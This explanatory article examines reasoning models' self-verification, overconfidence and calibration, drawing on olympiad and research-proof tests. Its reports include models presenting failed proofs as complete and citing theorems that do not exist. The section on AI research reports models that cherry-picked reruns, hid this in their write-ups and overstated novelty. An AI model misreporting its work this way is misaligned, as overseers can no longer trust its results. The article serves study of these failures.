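# Can reasoning models check their own work? Overconfidence, unjustified changes of method and self-verification in chain-of-thought text

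## What self-verification is, and what a reliable error check must do

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Its chain of thought on one problem is called a reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024, but OpenAI kept the traces private. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 with its traces fully visible, and much of the research on the contents of reasoning traces began with that model.

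Self-verification is text in a trace in which a model tests its own steps or answer without outside feedback. For example, the model writes "wait" or "let me verify that", goes over a step again, and keeps or changes its result. One such passage is called a recheck. Reflection is a wider term that also covers comments and revisions of any kind. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and "reconsider". They found such phrases in 96% of outputs from Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, and in 73% of outputs from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. These counts don't measure whether the checking catches errors.

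### What a recheck looks like

Suppose someone asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5. An invented trace, much shorter than a real one, might run:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, so 53 in all. Wait, let me check that. 100 divided by 3 is 33.3, so 33 is right, and 100 divided by 5 is 20. 33 + 20 = 53. Good. Hmm, but 15 is a multiple of both, so I have counted some numbers twice. There are 6 multiples of 15 up to 100, and 53 − 6 = 47. Let me try the same rule on 1 to 15: 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and the list 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 has 7 numbers. The answer is 47.

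The trace has two candidate answers, 53 and 47, which are answers that appear before the model commits to one. The passage ending in "Good" is a confirmatory recheck, which leaves the candidate unchanged. It repeats the arithmetic, which was correct, and does not address the actual mistake of counting 15, 30 and so on twice. "Hmm" opens a corrective recheck, which replaces a wrong answer with the right one. The trial on 1 to 15 is also confirmatory, but it tests the rule by a different method and could have failed. If the trace had stopped at "Good", a reader would have seen a wrong answer that had been checked.

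Real traces are longer and more repetitive. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, divided 400 of R1's traces into stages. R1 restates the problem, reaches an interim answer, and then reconsiders its assumptions, sometimes over many cycles. On a school question that comes down to 2 + 1, it reached 3 and then repeatedly returned to the same phrase in the question. On a harder question, about seating eight people round a table, it found the right answer, 720, on its first pass, but by cycle 20 it had also produced 240 and 480. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination and doubt that it reflects faithful monitoring of the reasoning.

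### What the training rewards

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model accordingly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, was scored only on whether its final answer was right and whether its output followed the required format, according to DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

For each question, the model writes 16 solutions. A rule scores each solution 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each solution's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so each solution is judged relative to the other 15. If 4 of the 16 are right and all are formatted correctly, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right solutions more likely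 and that of the wrong ones less likely.

That number applies to the whole solution, so a useless recheck in a correct solution gets the same +1.7 as the step that solved the problem, and a sound recheck in a wrong solution gets the same penalty as the mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this an outcome reward and contrasts it with a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but they do not show which step caused success or failure. DeepSeek's team still chose them because it had observed that models learn to exploit neural-network reward models during large-scale training.

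Checking only the final answer misses a good deal of bad reasoning. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B without its long thinking mode, 18.2% of the steps in right-answer solutions were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) finds that lucky guesses receive about the same reward as properly reasoned solutions, even from some reward models built to grade steps.

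Language models were reaching right answers through faulty steps before reasoning models existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had people mark each step of a model's solutions to school word problems. When the model started from a few worked examples and was then trained only on final answers, 12.4% of its right answers contained a faulty step even in the best case. A method that rewarded the steps lowered this to 3.8%. The markers often disagreed, so both figures are rough.

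Training that rewards correct final answers can still produce useful checking, because a recheck that corrects wrong answers increases the reward. But the reward does not distinguish such a recheck from one that appears in a correct solution without contributing to it.

### From Self-Refine to the "aha moment"

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which one model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback, up to four times. The loop raised scores by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. Most of the gain came from tasks like dialogue, or writing a sentence containing a given list of words. In mathematics the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The mathematics gain rose above 5 points when an outside source could tell the model that an answer was wrong.

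In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* how much self-correction had depended on outside help. Some earlier successes had used the true answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model could never spoil an answer it already had right. Huang and colleagues instead had models review and redo their answers alone, which they called intrinsic self-correction. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, whereas it had risen to 97.5% when the true answers were used. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. The GPT-4 figures for intrinsic self-correction come from only 200 questions, and the size of the drop varied with the wording of the request, but none of the wordings they tried on GPT-4-Turbo or Llama-2 produced a gain. Their explanation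 was that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". The debate has continued, and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) still treats revision without feedback as the more direct test of what a model can do with its own mistakes.

None of those models had the kind of training that produced R1, which is why R1 looked like a turning point. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and at one stage its use of "wait" jumped. In the example DeepSeek's team printed, the model is partway through an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back over its steps. The team had not explicitly taught it to reason this way, and took the "aha moment" as evidence that rewarding right answers was enough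 to produce it.

Later work has weakened that reading. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran R1-Zero's starting model and found that its output already contained "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero produced such passages more often, but they were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. DeepSeek acknowledges in an appendix that the starting model's training data included a significant volume of reasoning traces from the web.

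In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 models that almost never wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and 17 of the 18 still almost never wrote the word afterwards. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a standard mathematics test while writing "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens (word pieces), although its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. Large gains therefore do not require the word, and where it does appear, it has usually come from training data. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that a model can check its work without writing "wait". Writing the word also does not establish that a model has had an insight. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a large study of shifts in mid-reasoning, counts an "aha" moment only where a change of strategy improves performance.

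### Three questions about a check

A self-check can be judged on whether it detects errors, whether it changes the answer, and whether a reader can learn anything from its verdict. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and much of the disagreement over self-correction comes from failing to distinguish them.

To detect errors, a check must give a different result for wrong work than for right work. The "Good" in the invented trace fails this requirement because the same words would have followed a correct sum.

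Correcting an answer takes more than detecting an error. Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), splits self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. An experiment by Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, shows that models can fail to correct an error even when they don't have to detect it themselves. Eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote new trick questions to a set of explicit rules, and three of the eight also judged the results. The eight models then had to explain each identified failure and try again. In 97 of 120 classified failures, the retry repeated the original kind of fault. Revision can also make right answers wrong, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points to the need to count right answers preserved separately from wrong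 answers corrected.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes R1-family models that continued from reasoning containing a planted error. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55–78% of cases, they gave the right final answer but left the error uncorrected in the trace, so the text gave readers no sign of the recovery.

A model can monitor itself by using a recheck to steer what it writes next, or a person or second model can read its trace and try to judge or predict what it will do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from competing laboratories, calls outside monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways it can fail: the trace omits the relevant information, the trace contains it in a form that is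 hard to follow, or the trace states it plainly and the monitor still reaches the wrong conclusion.

Self-monitoring avoids some of this, because a model can act on information that it never writes down. Its weakness is that the checker shares the solver's tendencies. Across 37 models, Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least when a model checked its own solutions and most when it checked those of models from an unrelated family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a stricter test, using questions about medical images. Each checking model judged wrong answers without knowing which model had produced them, yet still accepted its own more often than general leniency would explain.

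### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A check's detection rate is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Judging a check requires both rates, because a check that flags every answer detects every error but also flags every right answer.

Suppose a model answers 80% of problems correctly and its recheck passes 98% of the right answers, a false-alarm rate of 2%. Over 1,000 problems, the model gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The recheck's usefulness then depends on how many of the 200 wrong answers it also passes.

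| | Lenient recheck | Strict recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers it passes | 90% | 30% |
| Detection rate | 10% | 70% |
| Right answers passed | 784 | 784 |
| Wrong answers passed | 180 | 60 |
| Chance that a passed answer is right | 784 of 964, about 81% | 784 of 844, about 93% |
| Flagged answers (right / wrong) | 16 / 20 | 16 / 140 |

Someone who sees that an answer has passed the lenient recheck has learned almost nothing: the chance that it is right has gone from 80% to 81%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule:

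odds of being right after a pass = (share of right answers passed ÷ share of wrong answers passed) × odds before

Before the recheck, the odds are 4 to 1. The lenient recheck multiplies them by 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or 1.09, and the strict one by 0.98 ÷ 0.30, or 3.27. A recheck with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however careful its text sounds. A second recheck multiplies the odds again only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two independent strict passes would raise the chance to about 98%, but repeating the same calculation adds almost nothing.

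The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of how well a recheck works. The lenient recheck gives the correct verdict on 804 problems out of 1,000, only four more than a rule of passing every answer would. Lu and colleagues use a better measure, the accuracy of the passed answers minus the accuracy of the model alone. In this example, the difference is 1.3 percentage points for the lenient recheck and 12.9 for the strict one.

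Rechecking can lower accuracy, as it did for Huang and colleagues. Suppose, with the same counts, that the model replaces every flagged answer, making all the flagged right answers wrong and half of the flagged wrong answers right. With the lenient recheck, it gains 10 right answers and loses 16, so its total falls from 800 to 794. With the strict recheck, it gains 70 and loses 16, so its total rises to 854.

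Kou and colleagues measured how often OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, writes "wait" after faulty and sound reasoning. They gave it partly finished solutions, some sound and some with one arithmetic error inserted, and looked for the word in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47.1% of the faulty passages and 19.9% of the sound ones. After reinforcement learning, those rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%. The word is therefore some evidence of an error, but it also follows a quarter of the sound passages, and the test did not measure whether the model went on to fix anything. Training can change such rates as a side effect, as it did here, or on purpose, as with models trained as verifiers. The rates also depend on the problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that harder problems mainly make a checking model worse at recognising right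 answers, which leads to more false alarms, but have no consistent effect on how many wrong answers it rejects.

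## Confident false proofs at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and after

Proof problems are a harder test of self-checking than problems with numerical answers. A solver can often check a number by putting it back into the question, but a proof can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step, which only someone who follows each step will notice. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a school competition with six proof problems. The leading models already performed about as well as the best human competitors on contests with only numerical answers, such as the AIME.

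Each model attempted each problem four times, which gave 264 solutions. The models were told to include every step of the proof and that skipping important steps would lower the grade. All four judges had been on a national olympiad team or in the final rounds of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of 7, so the six problems were worth 42 points in total. The judges read only the final solutions, not the reasoning traces, so the results cover the models' final claims, regardless of any doubts in the traces.

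The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best with 12.6 points, or 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points, less than 5%. Those seven made 168 attempts and earned full marks once, when Grok 3 solved problem 1.

In nearly every attempt, the model claimed to have solved the problem. Petrov and colleagues note two exceptions, both on problem 2, in which o3 admitted that it could not produce a rigorous solution. o3 averaged 0.0 across its four attempts at that problem, so it was right to admit failure in those two and wrong to claim success in the others. They add that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, though they did not test any.

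Neither USAMO grading nor the usual training rewards a model for admitting that it cannot solve a problem. A wrong proof and a blank page both earn 0 points at the USAMO. Under the final-answer scoring that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, admitting failure earns no more than a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Petrov and colleagues saw a more visible effect of such training in the models' habit of boxing a final answer even when the problem asks for a proof. Problem 5 asks for all positive integers k with a certain property, and QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, correctly concluded that these are the even numbers. It then assumed that it had to box a single answer and boxed 2, while noting that, strictly speaking, the correct answer was all even numbers.

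### Four kinds of error

The judges recorded the first error in each failed solution and put it in one of four classes. Errors of logic, such as unjustified leaps, were the most common. Claude 3.7, for example, showed that a claim held for one index and then treated it as true for all of them. Errors of assumption introduce a claim that is unproved or false. In the geometry problem, o3-mini assumed, without saying so, that a point lay outside a circle when it does not. The judges used "errors of creativity" for strategies that cannot work. In Problem 3, a game between Alice and Bob, most models tried to prove that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy.

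The fourth class is mistakes in algebra or arithmetic, which were rare except in the original DeepSeek-R1. On problem 5, that model had to add the fourth powers of 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1 and check whether the total was divisible by 8. It got 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8, and wrongly ruled out k = 4. The true total is 3,395,016, which is 8 × 424,377. The model could have caught the mistake quickly without redoing the sum, because the eight terms come in equal pairs and must add up to an even number, while 1,894,391 is odd.

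Logical errors are harder to catch in this way, because every calculation in the proof may be right. In Problem 2, for example, P is a polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term, and k is a number smaller than n. The task is to prove that if every divisor of P of the form aₖxᵏ + … + a₁x + a₀ has at least one zero coefficient, then P has a non-real root. A natural plan is to suppose that all the roots are real and then find a divisor of this form with no zero coefficients, which would be a contradiction.

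Google's Flash-Thinking followed this plan, but it first chose the roots itself, setting them to 1, 2, …, n. It correctly showed that the divisor (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) has no zero coefficients. For k = 2, for example, the divisor is x² − 3x + 2. Flash-Thinking then declared a contradiction and concluded that any P must have a nonreal root.

The solver cannot choose the roots in this problem. When they are all positive, the coefficients alternate in sign and none can be zero, but when some are negative, terms can cancel. For example, the roots 1 and −1 give x² − 1, in which the coefficient of x is zero. Flash-Thinking had proved the statement for one convenient polynomial and left out the cases that make the problem difficult. Rechecking the algebra would not have revealed the gap, because every line was correct. The model would have had to check whether its argument covered every polynomial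 the problem allows.

Petrov and colleagues often saw models notice a pattern in small cases and assert that it held in general. This works well when only the final number counts, since the pattern is usually right. o3-mini also frequently called crucial steps "trivial" and moved on without justifying them. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to cover such gaps with references, and in all four of its attempts at problem 6 it cited works that the judges could not find.

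Some solutions contained evidence against their own conclusions. In its attempt at problem 6, which required a proof, Flash-Thinking started one approach after another, wrote that "further investigation is needed to construct the correct argument", and ended with "The final answer is Yes".

### Models as markers

Petrov and colleagues also had three of the models mark the solutions. This is easier than checking one's own proof during a competition, because each marker received the marking scheme, a correct solution and a sample marked script. The table gives average totals out of 42 for six of the eleven models and for all eleven together.

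| Author of the proofs | Human judges | o3-mini as marker | Claude 3.7 as marker | o4-mini as marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

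The human judges gave o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points, while o3-mini gave them 19.5, about 22 times as many. It also ranked the proofs badly, which makes the inflated marks matter more. It gave its own proofs, the worst of the eleven sets, a higher mark than the best set, and gave its highest mark to QwQ's. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ benefited from writing simple solutions that are easy to follow. Marking like this is close to the recheck that multiplies the odds by 1, because it provides almost no evidence of whether a proof is right.

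OpenAI released o4-mini about three months after o3-mini, and its marks were much closer to the human ones, but it favoured OpenAI's models. On average, it overmarked OpenAI's four models by about 8.5 points and the other seven by about 2.8. Petrov and colleagues put the bias at 41.3% more points for OpenAI's models and judged o4-mini unsuitable as a sole marker. They don't establish a cause. OpenAI's models wrote unusually clear solutions, so o4-mini may have been rewarding style, or it may have been more likely to accept reasoning like its own. Developers have since trained models to mark proofs, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeekMath-V2.

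### The 2026 olympiads

Scores rose very quickly after that. *MathArena* (2025), a paper on a benchmark built from new competitions, reported that models still scored below 40% at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. At the 2026 USAMO, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% (about 40 points out of 42), according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*. Three models, including GPT-5.4, marked the proofs, and people reviewed the marks. GPT-5.4 was the most reliable marker. In July 2026 the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT reported in *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* that AI had achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

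These results mean that a reader of an olympiad proof by a leading model now has good reason to believe it. They don't mean that the models have become better at admitting failure, because two separate quantities determine how many false claims a model makes:

share of attempts that are false claims = share that fail × share of failures presented as successes

If a model presents every failure as a success and its failure rate falls from 70% to 5%, its rate of false claims falls by the same amount, although the model is no more candid than before. An olympiad score measures how often a model fails, not how often it admits failure. A nearly perfect score also leaves hardly any failures from which to estimate how often the model admits them, so that evidence has to come from tasks that the same generation of models still gets wrong.

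### First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians use problems from current research that have been solved but whose solutions have not yet been published. In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think themselves. The Sociable reported that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and that two held up under expert review. The mathematician Daniel Litt complained of errors deep inside tedious calculations and of citations that overstated published results. "The models are not very honest," he told Scientific American for *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

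The first round had no formal grading. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter test held in May and June. Four systems worked on ten new problems with no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times to draft, criticise and revise a solution. At least two specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. The editors then rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. If the first two ratings count as passes, 17 solutions passed and 22 failed.

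The editors' summaries make it possible to ask, for each failed solution, whether its text had admitted to being incomplete.

| System | Main model | Passed | Failed | Failures with a clear admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 9 | 2 |

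The summaries describe a clear admission in four of the 22 failures. Two more, both by Momus, are mixed. One was introduced as a partial solution but read for much of its length like a complete one, and the other contained signs that the model had detected an error. Four in 22 is a higher rate than the two concessions in 264 olympiad attempts, but part of the difference may be accidental. A fault in the Momus run led its controlling program to insert disclaimers into some outputs, so its admissions may not have come from the model itself. The summaries may also have left out some admissions, since the referees' main task was to judge the mathematics.

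ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is the closest match to the olympiad models, because it answered a single prompt with no harness. The editors did not report that it admitted any of its five failures. But OpenAI supplied the prompt, which instructed the model to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". That leaves little room for an honest partial answer, so the lack of reported admissions may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

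One of ChatGPT's failures was on Problem 4, from the geometer Larry Guth, which asks for a proof of certain inequalities about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT cited a theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers and deduced the result in a few lines. Guth's paper does not contain the theorem, which is essentially the statement to be proved.

The error on problem 5 is subtler. The problem concerns a random process, and the proof needed a certain property to hold from every starting point. ChatGPT cited a result that guarantees the property only from almost every starting point, which can leave out the points that matter. It had correctly identified this step as the "key point", but the result it cited does not justify the step. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

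There was a similar pattern across the referees' reports. The systems worked out routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest one, sometimes saying that it followed from "standard arguments". This resembles o3-mini's use of "trivial", though the prose is better. The amount of detail in a proof is also a poor guide to its soundness, because the detail is often on the routine steps instead of the hardest one.

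The best admission of failure in the round came from ProofCouncil, also on problem 4. Its solution made real progress beyond the published literature and stated very clearly that it did not establish the main result. It reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, which it did not try to justify and which the referees did not find promising. The attempt cost $951, against $10 for the ChatGPT attempt that invented a theorem. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, in Scientific American, reports Abouzaid's complaint about bills of almost $1,000 for a wrong answer. ProofCouncil's failure was still more useful to a mathematician deciding what to do next, because it did not need debunking. ProofCouncil ran mostly on the same model that had written the false proof, so the difference probably lies in how the harness used the model, although one problem is not enough to establish that.

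First Proof (2026) changed its scoring for the third round, in October, to favor giving no answer over giving a wrong one. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an unanswered problem scored 0. If a wrong proof loses a full point, submitting raises a system's expected score only when its chance of being right is above one half. At the USAMO, which had no penalty for wrong proofs, even a 1% chance would have justified an attempt.

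The five systems used the new option differently. ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly, three more than in June. GPT-6 Astra, on its own, answered seven correctly, two more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had. A harness named MerLean answered four correctly. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's system running on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and answered three of the other five correctly. The paper mentions no refusals by the other systems. Humanize, built on the open model Kimi K3, solved none, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

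Siege thus failed to solve seven problems and declined to submit proofs for five of them. Counted as a recheck, that is a detection rate of about 70%, far above anything in the earlier rounds. The false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody graded the work that Siege chose not to submit. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, so it must have solved at least two of the five that Siege declined. Either Siege could not find proofs that were within reach of another model, or it found some and rejected them. The result shows that a current system can recognise many of its own failures when wrong answers are penalised. The test did not cover whether Claude Opus 5.5 would do the same without the harness.

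### Overstated results in AI research

Referees can usually agree on whether a proof is complete. Much other work has no such standard, so an author can mislead readers without stating anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test involving such work. The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a new post-training technique, a method for improving a language model after its initial training on text. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

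Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than these. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept those with good results. Scores vary by chance between runs, so keeping the best ones raises the reported score even if the method does nothing. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will average about 1.2 points above the method's true mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised this beforehand. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's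 left them out.

This failure differs from the one at the 2025 olympiad. The models that made false claims there may not have noticed their errors, and nobody can say how often that was so because the judges did not read the traces. Fable 5 and Sol had identified the problem with their results in writing but did not mention it in the write-up, so better error detection would not have helped. Owen and Bye leave open whether the two models were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently.

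The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described at length mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged earlier work the models had drawn on. Epoch AI then tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score in the test with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its account did not mention SDPO, although it had searched the code it was given for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several poor results, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. The test shows that such accounts persist in models released well after those that had nearly mastered the olympiad, but it used one target method and only a few models, so it cannot show how common they are.

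## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A claim to have proved a theorem is all or nothing, but researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage and compare that with how often it is right. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Stated confidence helps people decide which answers to check. Researchers can also use it to test self-verification, because if rechecking gives a model real evidence about its answers, its confidence should be higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

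### Calibration error and overconfidence

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, typically ten bands of ten points each. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

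Suppose a model answers 20 questions, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 40%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 10 points too high |
| 40% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points too low |
| Average 65% | 20 | 13 | 65% | correct on average |

The ECE is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.10. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, which here is 0.65 − 0.65 = 0, because the two errors cancel. If only three of the answers given at 40% confidence had been right, confidence would have been too high in both bands and both measures would have been 0.10. ECE is always at least as large as overconfidence.

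A low ECE can also be uninformative. A model that stated 65% for all 20 answers would have an ECE of 0, but readers couldn't use its stated confidence to tell which seven answers were wrong. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the model that always states 65%, 0.66 for the model in the table, and 1 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

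### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used a preregistered analysis plan to test eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. These models are well behind today's best, so the figure may not apply to current models.

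Whether confidence matches accuracy also depends heavily on the questions. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, accuracy averaged 58.6% and most models were overconfident. On school science questions and SAT reading passages, nearly all were underconfident. OpenAI's o3 answered 97.7% of the SAT questions correctly with an average confidence of 75.6%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues' statistical explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls less than accuracy does when questions get harder. A test with more hard questions will therefore make the same model look more overconfident.

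In one of their tests, which resembles a recheck, each model read a passage, a question and an answer that the prompt described as the model's own, then rated the chance that the answer was right. 52.1% of the answers were right and the rest were fabricated. o3's ratings averaged 53.8%, with an ECE of 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 95.7%, with an ECE of 0.45. Claude's ratings of the fabricated answers must have averaged at least 91%, even if it rated every right answer 100%, so its ratings were almost useless as a check on those answers.

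Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, which varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. In a typical item, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, then estimates how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability for any guess. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

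The five models that the study classes as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on this test, against 0.150 for the six chat models. They also adjusted their confidence better to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rose as questions got harder, on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does and 1 means that confidence does not change. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was almost the same whether the margin was 1 year or 20.

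Some of this advantage may come from memory. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of having memorized the life tables in about 71% of their answers, and o3 did in half. When these answers and those with weaker signs were removed, the gap was still 0.044 against 0.133, but only 35 to 45 answers remained for each of the three models.

The division into reasoning and chat models is also doubtful. On the logic puzzles, R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95–97%, while the two Claude models in the reasoning group scored 42% and 45%, not far above most of the chat models. Both Claude models can run with or without long reasoning, and these scores suggest that they ran without it. Yet one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an ECE of only 0.040 on LifeEval. Part of the apparent benefit of reasoning may instead come from the models being newer or better.

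### What reasoning training changes

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison, between models that share a base but differ in their later training. Qwen2.5-32B is an ordinary chat model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the same base trained to imitate R1's reasoning traces, and Skywork-32B is that distilled model after further training with reinforcement learning. The paper also compares R1 with DeepSeek's chat model V3. The table gives results on the AIME, which tests deduction, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that mostly test knowledge.

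| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 9.7% | 0.752 | 5.3% | 0.623 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 7.3% | 0.702 |
| Skywork-32B | 51.3% | 0.183 | 6.8% | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 23.0% | 0.570 | 21.4% | 0.515 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 0.136 | 29.7% | 0.324 |

On the AIME, ECE falls steeply, mainly because accuracy rises towards the stated confidence. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE, or about 85% for Qwen2.5-32B and 90% for R1-Distill. Confidence would then have risen by about 5 points while accuracy rose by 56. The reasoning models were also better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, with AUROC rising from 0.70 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.81 for R1-Distill and 0.93 for Skywork.

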